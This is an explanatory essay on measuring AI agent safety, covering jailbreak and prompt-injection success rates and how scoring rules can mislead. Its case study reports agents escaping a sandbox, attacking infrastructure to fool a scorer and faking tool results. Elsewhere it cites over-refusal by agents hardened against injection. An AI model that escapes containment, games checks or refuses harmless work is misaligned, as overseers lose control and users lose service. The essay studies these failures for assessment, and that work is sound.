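On direct requests, Llama 4 Maverick looks slightly safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with jailbreaks its failure rate is more than 100 times Claude's. A buyer who relied on the direct results would pick the wrong model for any service open to the public. Tong and colleagues found similar changes in ranking on scientific questions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly better than most models on direct requests but gave forbidden answers more than half the time under attack.

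Three of the 18 models, including Sonnet 4.5, failed less often with jailbreaks than without, possibly because the jailbreaks were old enough for the models to recognise. But an attacker can also ask directly, so a model's worst case cannot be better than its result on direct requests. Sonnet 4.5's 0.27% is an average over five particular methods, so it understates what an attacker could achieve by picking the best method for each request. The high scores are averages too, so Llama 4 Maverick's exploitability is probably worse than 30.47% suggests.

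### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, using automated methods that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and improved the attack. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences.

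The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that restructure the prompt to help the model keep to the user's request, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% under a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95%. For a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

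These results show that most of the original claims were far too optimistic, but they don't show what a typical criminal could do. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. In some tests, the attacker could also see how confident a filter was that a message was malicious, which a real service might hide. The contestants' 100% is a collective result, so one success among hundreds of people was enough.

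*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, which did not know which defence was in place or exactly what the user had asked for, and could observe only how often an injection succeeded. A language model used that feedback to improve the injection over six rounds for each target. The tests covered ten defences on five models in tasks such as banking, travel and shopping.

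PIGuard, a filter that screens what an agent reads for malicious instructions, blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but after six rounds of adaptation, attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. For another filter, DataFilter, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The model also mattered, since attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got past PIGuard in only 4.6% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against PIGuard. The two studies used different set-ups, so budget and access may not explain the whole gap, but together they show that a single number is a poor summary of a defence.

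A low attack success rate can also reflect the model more than the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so any filter added to it would have looked effective. Most of the models in the study are small or older, and the rates may be lower for the latest large models. The comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks is more likely to apply to those models than the exact percentages are.

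### What a success rate needs beside it

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets, such as requests, for which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the established one got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

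Repeating a request can be an effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, unaltered, up to 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

The judge decides whether an attack worked, and may be a person, a program or another language model. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is:

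reported rate = (share of real successes the judge detects × α) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − α))

If the true success rate is 1%, and a judge detects 90% of real successes but wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes, the reported rate will be about 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. The judge's errors can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. One system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

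Even a perfect judge cannot compensate for a badly chosen set of requests. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which few people would consider dangerous to answer.

The stopping rule matters because a search that ends early can make a system look strong. In the nine rounds of KataGo training, three intermediate versions seemed to resist their adversaries fairly well. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions were no stronger than the final one and that the adversaries had got stuck during training. Testers should report whether they stopped at the first success, after a fixed number of attempts or when they ran out of ideas.

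The jailbreak success rate also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. DeepSeek V3.2 and its Speciale variant have similar names and the same basic design, but jailbreaks succeeded 9.60% of the time on one and 45.33% on the other.

Finally, attacks on a system that refuses everything never succeed, but the system is useless. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by between a quarter and a half on every model Ma and colleagues tested. *Foundation Model Self-Play* avoided rewarding excessive refusal by rejecting any defence that could not answer harmless questions.

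For the refund agent, a report might state the following.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempt budget | 500 messages per tester, from no more than five accounts |
| Access | The public chat window and a written description of the filters |
| Goal and judge | A refund that the customer was not owed, confirmed from order and payment records |
| Stopping rule | Every tester sends all 500 messages, even after succeeding |
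| System version | The model, instructions, tools and filters in use on 1 March |
| Wrong refusals | The share of 1,000 valid claims rejected with the same filters switched on |

When a system is stable, it is important that testers continue after a success, to see whether they can repeat the attack. A team that only wants to know whether a weakness exists can skip most of this testing. The shop, for example, has reason enough to act after one reproducible wrongful refund. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much adversarial testing aims to find examples of bad behaviour, not to measure how common it is.

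### Systems with few permissions

A weakness may do little harm if the system has little power. An attacker gains almost nothing by taking over a chatbot that can only discuss opening hours, even if the attack always works. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that an injection that produces misleading text in a chatbot can cause unauthorised actions in an agent with tools. It recommends giving agents only the permissions they need. Because exploitability measures harm, cutting permissions can reduce it even when the weakness remains.

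Evidence from Ma and colleagues supports this approach. On GPT-4o-mini, their attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence and 28.0% with PIGuard, but only 7.7% with Progent, which restricts the agent's actions to those the user's request seems to require. Progent also reduced usefulness less, lowering the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. Ma and several colleagues also developed ROPE, another design that did well, but the result for Progent doesn't depend on that.

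Restrictions work less well when the user's request is vague. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the right actions depend on text that an attacker may have edited. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, 54.2% of attacks on requests like this succeeded, compared with 17.3% when the user spelled out the whole task. Progent and two similar designs kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. But for many vague requests, Progent and DRIFT, one of the other two designs, allowed the agent only to read information, so it could not have carried out a legitimate list either. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

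Read access alone can be dangerous. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose sensitive data when the assistant processed a specially written email, without the user clicking on anything. Removing a system's tools does not help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

Small permissions can also add up. The shop lets its agent refund up to $200 without approval. If the agent is as stable as System B, 901 successful attacks at $200 each would cost about $180,000. The shop therefore needs a limit on total refunds without approval, such as $2,000 a day, as well as the limit on each refund. The payment service should enforce the total limit, because an attacker who can manipulate the model may be able to make it exceed a limit set only in its instructions.

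The daily limit would sometimes delay honest customers, and a fraudster could use up the allowance every morning. But it caps the loss at $2,000 a day even if someone finds an attack that works every time. No amount of attack testing can provide that assurance, because a test shows only the harm the testers managed to cause.

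## Whether the four properties are really separate

A daily limit on refunds makes the shop's agent less exploitable without changing the model's behaviour, which suggests that exploitability and behavioural stability are different properties. A sceptic could reply that they differ only in theory, because systems tend to be either good or bad in all four respects.

People who defend the division may be claiming that the four properties differ in meaning, that a system can be strong on one and weak on another, or, most ambitiously, that the properties vary independently across the systems people actually build. Examples can establish the first two claims, but the third requires measurements of many systems.

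### What examples can prove

A single case is enough to show that two properties differ in meaning. The unapproved $350 refund was the right amount but broke a rule, so doing the task is not the same as compliance. Cases in both directions help show that two properties can vary independently. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock is stable but exploitable, while choosing evenly at random among the three moves is unstable but not exploitable.

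The independence is incomplete because some of the definitions overlap. A fragile high-risk system, for example, cannot fully comply with the EU's AI Act.

Examples also can't show how common a combination is. A tall, thin man proves that height and weight are different properties, but someone who knows only a person's height can still make a useful guess at their weight. If the four properties were related like that, the shop could run only the cheapest of the four assessments and infer the other results fairly accurately.

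### Why the properties might move together

General capability is the most plausible common cause, because one improvement could raise several scores at once. A more capable model may be better at understanding a misspelt message, remembering that large refunds need approval, and noticing that a courier's loss notice looks forged.

One defect can also appear under several headings. Suppose the refund agent sends a payment again whenever the confirmation is late. This is a failure of technical robustness, and it breaks the shop's rule of one refund per order. It also makes the agent's behaviour unstable, because customers with identical claims get different amounts depending on how busy the payment service is. A fraudster who learns how to delay the confirmation can exploit the defect. An assessor who reported four faults would exaggerate the problem, since a check for earlier payments would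 fix all four.

A single defect can cause all four symptoms, which is a good reason to record the defect as well as its effects. It is a weaker reason to merge the properties, because the same symptoms could also have four unrelated causes, each needing its own repair.

*Safetywashing* (2024) calculated a general capability score that explained around 70% of the variation in chat models' performance across benchmarks. It then correlated safety scores with that score and with the computing power used in training. A high correlation suggests that a safety benchmark largely measures capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, according to the study. The models it examined are now old, and it tested whether safety scores track capability, not whether they track one another.

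### Do safety scores share one factor?

Factor analysis can help show whether the four properties are separate. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Scores on capability tests come close to being explained by one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the results of 156 language models on ten capability benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

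Safety tests seem to be less unified. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and two explained 69%, but both fits were poor. Three factors explained 77% and fitted the data well. The researchers interpret the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01) but was correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

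The factor names may not match what the factors measure. Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, grouped with a truthfulness test instead of with the main refusal tests. The two benchmarks behind the contextual harm factor are the only two of the eight that score answers by searching for particular strings of text, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

Even so, the study is good evidence against treating safety as one quantity. It is only indirect evidence that the four properties are separate, because none of the eight benchmarks measures recovery from a broken tool, variation between runs, the quality of an operator's records, or resistance to an attacker who adapts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compared 56 benchmarks, supports the same conclusion and has the same limitation. It found that tests of the same capability generally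 ranked models in similar orders, while tests of the same safety concept did not. The paper adds that this need not mean the safety tests are badly made, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

Tests of agents also give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models through three agent-safety benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out, and InjecAgent measures whether it follows instructions planted by an attacker. R-Judge measures how well a model judges whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

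| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge: harmless records recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A different model came first on each test. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst score for recognising harmless records. It is a small model, and AgentHarm counts any part of a harmful task left undone as safe, so the model may have scored well partly because it was unable to complete the tasks.

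Wang, Han and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, AgentHarm and R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They therefore make no claim about underlying factors. The near-zero result also depends on which developers are included, since removing a single developer's models could move it to between −0.22 and +0.39.

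In their results, models that scored higher on knowledge tests also completed more simulated retail tasks, with a correlation of 0.60, but they did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. If those figures hold up, capability is a common cause that improves some kinds of conduct and worsens others, so a buyer could not use it as a substitute for measuring each kind of conduct.

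### Why low correlations are weak evidence

Two scores can be unrelated because the properties are unrelated or because the tests are poor. Random measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, by a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Unreliable tests can make two properties look more separate than they are. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. If two properties have a true correlation of 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the scores is only 0.4. This is a realistic concern, because Gringras's study of scaffolds estimated the reliability of its combined safety score at about 0.25, though with great uncertainty.

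Scoring rules are another problem. In the R-Judge benchmark, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690 on the headline measure, which is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues scored. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely on pass-or-fail rates, which don't measure how serious a failure is. Two tests might therefore give very similar failure rates and still be poor guides to which system causes more harm.

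None of these studies measured all four properties on the same large set of systems. Rabanser and colleagues came closest for two of them, but most of their models scored near the maximum when tools failed, so the scores vary too little to show whether the more robust models were also more consistent. Compliance is even harder to compare with the other properties because it depends partly on the operator, so two companies can run the same model and have very different compliance records.

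A proper test would need several dozen systems and at least two measures of each property. If the properties are separate, two measures of exploitability should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a measure of stability. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that the four properties vary independently in practice is plausible but unproven.

### How one property affects another

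Some links between the properties are causal. When an agent's responses vary randomly, an attacker who repeats a refused request is more likely to succeed. Weak records can also hide instability. If the shop's log omits the model version, for example, staff who notice a rise in refunds can't tell whether an update changed the agent or customers began sending different claims.

Hardening a model against attack can also make it refuse legitimate work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored higher on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on answering harmless requests that sound alarming (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). This is a comparison between models, so it does not prove that training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it refuse harmless ones.

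Li and Zhao (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They report that agents trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. The training did not reliably stop attacks either. When a planted message described deleting a user's account as a quality check, the original model refused, but one of the trained models obeyed in 78% of such attacks. Li and Zhao think the training taught models to react to suspicious words, which the message did not contain.

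Two properties are separate if a repair can change one without changing the other, even when one causally depends on the other. The daily refund limit is such a repair. Adding employees' names to the approval log improves compliance without changing any payments. Running the model at a temperature of zero may make its replies more consistent, but it has no effect on a message that already works every time.

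### Whether governance belongs on the list

Governance compliance differs from the other three properties because much of the evidence for it lies outside the software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* makes safety and robustness one of its two main dimensions and privacy and system security the other. It treats accountability as background and lists audit logs among the things that support the rest. On this view, records let people check whether a system is safe but are not part of its safety. The robot benchmark by Qin and colleagues instead scores permission, human override and record-keeping directly.

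Each view suits a different part of compliance. A limit on authority is a dimension of safety in the same sense as the other properties, because it constrains what the system does and a breach can itself cause harm, as when an agent pays out money it had no permission to spend. A log does not prevent that payment, but people can use it to discover the breach and check the other findings.

An assessor should report whether a failure was in the agent's behaviour or in the shop's record-keeping. An agent that exceeds its authority in a test is unsafe in that respect. If the shop has lost the test records, the assessor learns very little about the agent and cannot rely on results that depended on them. The two requirements can still share a heading, which is convenient because laws usually include both.

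### A rival division based on actions

Li and Zhao divide safety into competence, restraint and resistance, and a safe action must have all three. An action is competent if it achieves what the user intended, restrained if it uses no more authority than the user granted, and resistant if no attacker is directing it.

Li and Zhao developed this division because many tests score only whether a model refuses malicious requests and carries out harmless ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. One agent uses a tool that can reach only that folder, while another uses a tool with access to the whole account. Both carry out the harmless request, so both get full marks. This kind of test misses the second agent's excess authority, however many cases it includes. They cite a study in which models used the least authority necessary throughout a task on fewer than 15% of requests, even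 when nobody was attacking them.

| What the assessor wants to know | In the four-way division | In Li and Zhao's division |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system do its job when conditions change? | Technical robustness | Part of competence |
| Does it stay within its authority? | Governance compliance | Restraint |
| Can the operator show what happened? | Governance compliance | Not included |
| Does it act the same way every time? | Behavioural stability | Not included |
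| Can an attacker make it cause harm? | Exploitability | Resistance |

Their division is better for judging a single action, and it makes overreach easy to see instead of grouping it with paperwork. But it has no category for consistency, which is a pattern across many actions, or for what the operator does around the system.

Li and Zhao also conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, because the text the model reads does not include what the user has authorised. This claim is too strong for the refund agent, whose instructions can state the $200 limit. It is more convincing when the user has not stated the limits. Their advice to enforce limits outside the model is sensible in both cases.

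### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 involved almost every kind of failure discussed so far. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But many of them found a way to message each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

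The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

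OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested the isolated environment, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws in a service inside it. This fits the definition of exploitability, except that the adversary searching for weaknesses was the system under test.

Containment alone does not fully explain what happened, because OpenAI had already repaired the environment once without addressing the agents' tendency to look for a way out. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage. Staff blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed testing, but by 8 July agents had regained access to the internet.

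**Governance.** One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May (message-board activity and forbidden internet access), but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI had also not applied all of its public products' safeguards to these tests. The company estimates that the system it had in August for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Because this is OpenAI's own estimate and is based on a later system, it may overstate what the company could have done in July.

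Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* gives the most extreme version of this reading: "No model malfunctioned — the governance did." That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own finding that the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. It also doesn't explain why so many agents behaved that way.

A company may comply with the law and still be poorly governed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for how well developers manage risks from internal use. It also quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the break-in apparently would not count as a reportable incident under SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois. An assessor who checked only the legal requirements could therefore have passed a company whose teams failed to share a serious warning.

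Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the exercise, but they expected the scoring program to check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

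Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, contrary to an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, though some refused. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

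This reading explains the persistence, which the other two do not, but it can make the problem seem to lie only in the model. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold. Better conduct by the model also would not have fixed the failure to pass on May's warnings.

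Agents had faked tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to deceive the scoring program rather than people. But they show how an agent's behaviour can damage the records that people need to judge compliance.

The evidence is stronger for the agents' conduct than for OpenAI's governance. Wijk and colleagues saw unredacted transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards and its own investigation worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

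The four-way division separates the weak environment from the warnings that weren't acted on, but it handles the agents' conduct awkwardly. Their overreach counts as a breach of authority under governance compliance, while the difference between agents that joined in and agents that refused counts as instability. Li and Zhao's "restraint" describes the overreach more directly. Their "resistance" also covers an agent that objected to running unauthorised code, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". But Li and Zhao's division doesn't cover the team that saw the warning signs in May.

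OpenAI is now isolating its tests more strictly, writing clearer rules for reporting concerns, and training models to stop when a task is impossible. Any one of these measures might have prevented the break-in, so an assessor cannot tell from the break-in alone which failure mattered most.

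## What is lost in a single safety score

An assessor who has tested the shop's refund agent for all four properties has four findings to report. The shop's managers, choosing between this agent and a rival product, may prefer a composite score, which is a single number computed from several measurements. Such a score makes the comparison easy, but it can favour an agent that fails completely in one respect.

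### How an average hides a failure

Most composite scores are weighted means. The assessor puts every measurement on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher meaning better, and assigns weights that add up to 1. With K measurements, q₁ to q_K, the score is:

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K

For exploitability, the scale measures resistance to attack, so that higher is better here too.

Suppose Agent A scores 1 for technical robustness, governance compliance and behavioural stability but 0 for resistance to attack, while Agent B scores 0.7 for all four. An equally weighted average gives A 0.75 and B 0.70. Managers who chose by this average would buy A, even though anyone who knew how to attack it could make it give them money.

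A heavier weight on resistance to attack helps only up to a point. At a weight of 0.4, A falls to 0.60 and loses to B, but it would still beat an agent that scored 0.5 throughout. Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that every weighted mean has this flaw. For any dimension that matters, with weight w, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else totals 1 − w. A system that scores b on every dimension totals b. If b lies between 0 and 1 − w, the first system wins even though it is worse on the dimension that matters. Such a b exists whenever w is less than 1, that is, whenever the score includes anything else.

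Lonkar studies software that reads invoices and bank statements, where thousands of correct letters can outweigh one misplaced decimal point in a single score. The proof shows that such masking is always possible, but not that it is common. Reynolds (2026) reports a real case in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, which used three language models to grade 54 model outputs. The best grader matched Reynolds's own labels for task success 77.8% of the time, while always answering "success" would have matched 66.7% of the time. But the best grader never used the label "partial success", so it got all 11 partial successes wrong.

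Lonkar accepts using a composite score to rank systems that have already met every requirement, but not to decide whether they have met them. If the shop requires at least 0.6 on each property, Agent A is excluded before the ranking.

In some fields, it is harmless for a high score on one measure to offset a low score on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) uses the example of a United Nations index of technological achievement, on which Finland came first with 74 out of 100 despite scoring only 19 for patents. That seems reasonable, because a country can be technologically advanced through its universities and internet access without registering many patents. But a refund agent's stable behaviour during a payment outage does not recover money it has paid to a fraudster.

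### A composite with a safety cap

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to keep the convenience of an average while limiting how much high scores can hide a low one. Developed under an Indian government internship programme, the software scores AI agents from 0 to 100 on ten components and combines the results into a "Composite Trust Score". Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent with zero for security and full marks on everything else would otherwise get 92. To prevent this, the software caps the total at 30 if an agent scores 29.9 or less on security, faithfulness to what its tools report, or keeping to the expected sequence of steps.

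The cap applies only when a failure is severe enough to trigger it. The security score is a weighted mean over six kinds of attack. An agent that always falls for a tampered tool, which has a weight of 0.15, but resists the other five kinds would score 85 for security. If the attack lowered no other component score, the agent's overall score would fall by only 1.2 points, to 98.8. The attack would probably lower some other scores too, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

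The cap also makes the total drop abruptly at its threshold. With full marks elsewhere, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, while 29.9 gives 30. No test of an AI agent is precise enough to justify a 64-point drop for a difference of a tenth of a point. A zero for alignment, which covers the agent's reasoning about harmful requests, doesn't trigger the cap and leaves a total of 90.

Nag and colleagues publish all ten component scores beside the total, so a careful reader can find these failures. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the weights against evidence.

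### What the weights assume

People usually choose weights by asking how important each dimension is. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show that a weight in a weighted mean cannot measure importance. It sets a rate of exchange. If a system loses one unit on dimension j, the gain on dimension r that leaves the total unchanged is:

gain needed on r = w_j ÷ w_r

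When a safety score weights robustness and resistance to attack equally, a gain of 0.1 in robustness exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 in resistance to attack, whether almost nobody or almost anybody can defraud the agent.

The exchange rate also depends on the units. Suppose the shop scores resistance to attack as 1 minus monthly fraud losses divided by $50,000. An extra $5,000 of fraud lowers the agent's score by 0.1. If the assessor divides by $100,000 instead, the same $5,000 lowers it by 0.05, so fraud counts half as much even though the weights are unchanged. Munda and Nardo make the same point with national statistics, where switching from total income to income per person requires new weights to keep the same trade-off. They add that converting everything to a common range does not remove the problem, because the conversion depends on the range chosen.

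The OECD handbook describes all weights as value judgements, including equal ones. It also warns that equal weights can favour the group with more tests. For example, if an assessor gives equal weight to seven tests of ability and one of security, ability makes up seven-eighths of the score. *AgentAudit* classes seven of its components as capability, and their combined weight is 0.78.

Combining related measurements can also count the same thing more than once. The refund agent's duplicate payments, for example, would lower all four of its scores. The OECD suggests giving less weight to overlapping measures, but cautions that two correlated measures may capture different things, so statistics alone can't show whether they overlap.

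### The share of dangerous requests

A model can mistakenly refuse a harmless request (over-refusal) or answer a dangerous one (under-refusal). Combining these two kinds of mistake into one error rate involves an assumption about how many requests are dangerous, as Reynolds points out, and another about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

Consider two hypothetical models.

| | Permissive model | Cautious model |
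|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 15% |
| Dangerous requests answered | 20% | 2% |
| All errors, if half of requests are dangerous | 11% | 8.5% |
| All errors, if one request in ten is dangerous | 3.8% | 13.7% |

The ranking changes between the last two rows even though the models are the same. A benchmark of mostly dangerous requests favours the cautious model, while one of mostly harmless requests favours the permissive one.

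Ordinary traffic may contain a much smaller share of dangerous requests than either row. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the cautious model is the better choice only when a dangerous answer does more than about 720 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That ratio is plausible for weapon instructions but unlikely for a tasteless joke. A single error rate gives both mistakes equal weight, although its users rarely consider them equally bad.

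Reynolds therefore reports over-refusal and under-refusal separately. A company could combine them into one score using the mix of requests it expects and how serious each kind of error would be in its own service. It would have to defend those estimates, and the score would not apply to another company's service.

The same problem affects tests of graders. One grader in Reynolds's trial agreed with the labels for policy compliance 88.9% of the time, but always answering "compliant" would have scored 85.2%. The grader caught only three of the seven breaches.

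### Is there a common scale?

A weighted mean also requires that 0.7 on one dimension be comparable with 0.7 on another. A robustness ratio of 0.7 may be tolerable, but a compliance score of 0.7 might mean that the operator is breaking the law by meeting only seven of its ten legal duties.

The word "compliance" can mislead. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) explains that its "compliance" score is a statistical composite of accuracy, explainability and robustness. A high score does not show that anyone has obeyed a law. The three measures share a statistical framework, so comparing them with each other is more defensible than comparing a test result with a legal duty.

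The paper also leaves open which kind of mean to use. It lists the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, the geometric mean and the quadratic mean, which is the square root of the average of the squared scores. For Agent A, these give 0.75, 0 and 0.87. The same measurements can lead to very different verdicts, depending on a choice that few readers would notice.

### Other ways to combine the findings

The table applies seven rules to the same two agents, with equal weights wherever a rule uses them.

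| Rule | Agent A (1, 1, 1, 0) | Agent B (0.7 throughout) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.70 | A |
| Quadratic mean | 0.87 | 0.70 | A |
| Vote between dimensions | Wins three | Wins one | A |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.70 | B |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.70 | B |
| Gates at 0.6 | Fails one | Passes all | B |
| Pareto comparison | Better on three | Better on one | Neither |

With four equal weights, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the scores, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. It also gives developers more reason to improve their weakest score than an arithmetic mean does. For an agent that scores 0.9 on three properties and 0.3 on the fourth, raising the weak score by 0.1 raises the geometric mean by about 0.05, while raising a strong score by 0.1 raises it by less than 0.02. Either change raises the arithmetic mean by 0.025.

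A geometric mean fully prevents high scores from compensating for a low one only when the low score is zero. If Agent A scored 0.25 for resistance to attack, its geometric mean would be 0.71 and it would beat Agent B again. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the geometric form "non-compensatory", but the OECD is more accurate in saying that geometric weights still express trade-offs, with less compensation for low scores.

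*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, gives the worst performer on a measure a score of zero, then replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the calculation still works. A zero therefore means only that an organisation came last. A safety score built the same way could fall close to zero for a system that was only slightly worse than several excellent rivals. The paper's more useful suggestion is to calculate both means and check whether they disagree, since a system that ranks well only on the arithmetic mean has a weakness that its strengths are hiding.

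Taking the minimum of the four scores prevents a high score on one property from offsetting a low score on another. But it relies heavily on a common scale, because the assessor has to know that 0.6 for robustness is worse than 0.7 for compliance. It also ignores improvements in the other scores. An agent that scores 0.7 on one property and 1 on the other three ties with Agent B, whose lowest score is also 0.7, though almost any buyer would prefer the first agent.

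Measurement error makes the minimum too low on average. If all four of an agent's true scores are 0.7 and each measurement has a typical error of 0.05, the lowest measured score will average about 0.65. One badly calibrated test can decide the result, an objection that *A Reference-Free Score* also raises.

A score labelled "worst case" can still be an average. The worst-case option on the dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) takes the model's lowest score on each test item across several conditions, then averages those scores over a group of items, so good answers to most items can hide a disastrous answer to one.

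A gate is a minimum requirement on one dimension that no other result can offset. Gates need no common scale, so the shop can set an accuracy threshold for robustness, a dollar limit for fraud and a yes-or-no test for legal permission. But someone has to choose the thresholds, and that choice can change which systems pass. At a threshold of 0.6, Agent B passes and Agent A fails, while at 0.8 both fail. Gates also treat a narrow pass and a perfect score alike. Lonkar also requires a minimum total score, so a system that barely passes every gate can still fail overall.

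Under Pareto comparison, one system is better than another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This requires no weights, thresholds or common scale, but it often yields no ranking. If two systems are equally likely to lead on each of four unrelated dimensions, the chance that one of them leads on all four is only one in eight.

Real results sometimes allow a partial ranking. Wang, Han and colleagues reported agent-safety scores for four models on three tests. Both o3-mini and GPT-4.1 nano beat Mistral Large on every test, but the other four pairs have no Pareto ranking. A buyer could discard Mistral Large, but would need some other reason to choose among the remaining three. Even a system that beats every rival on every dimension may be unsafe, because Pareto comparison has no minimum standard.

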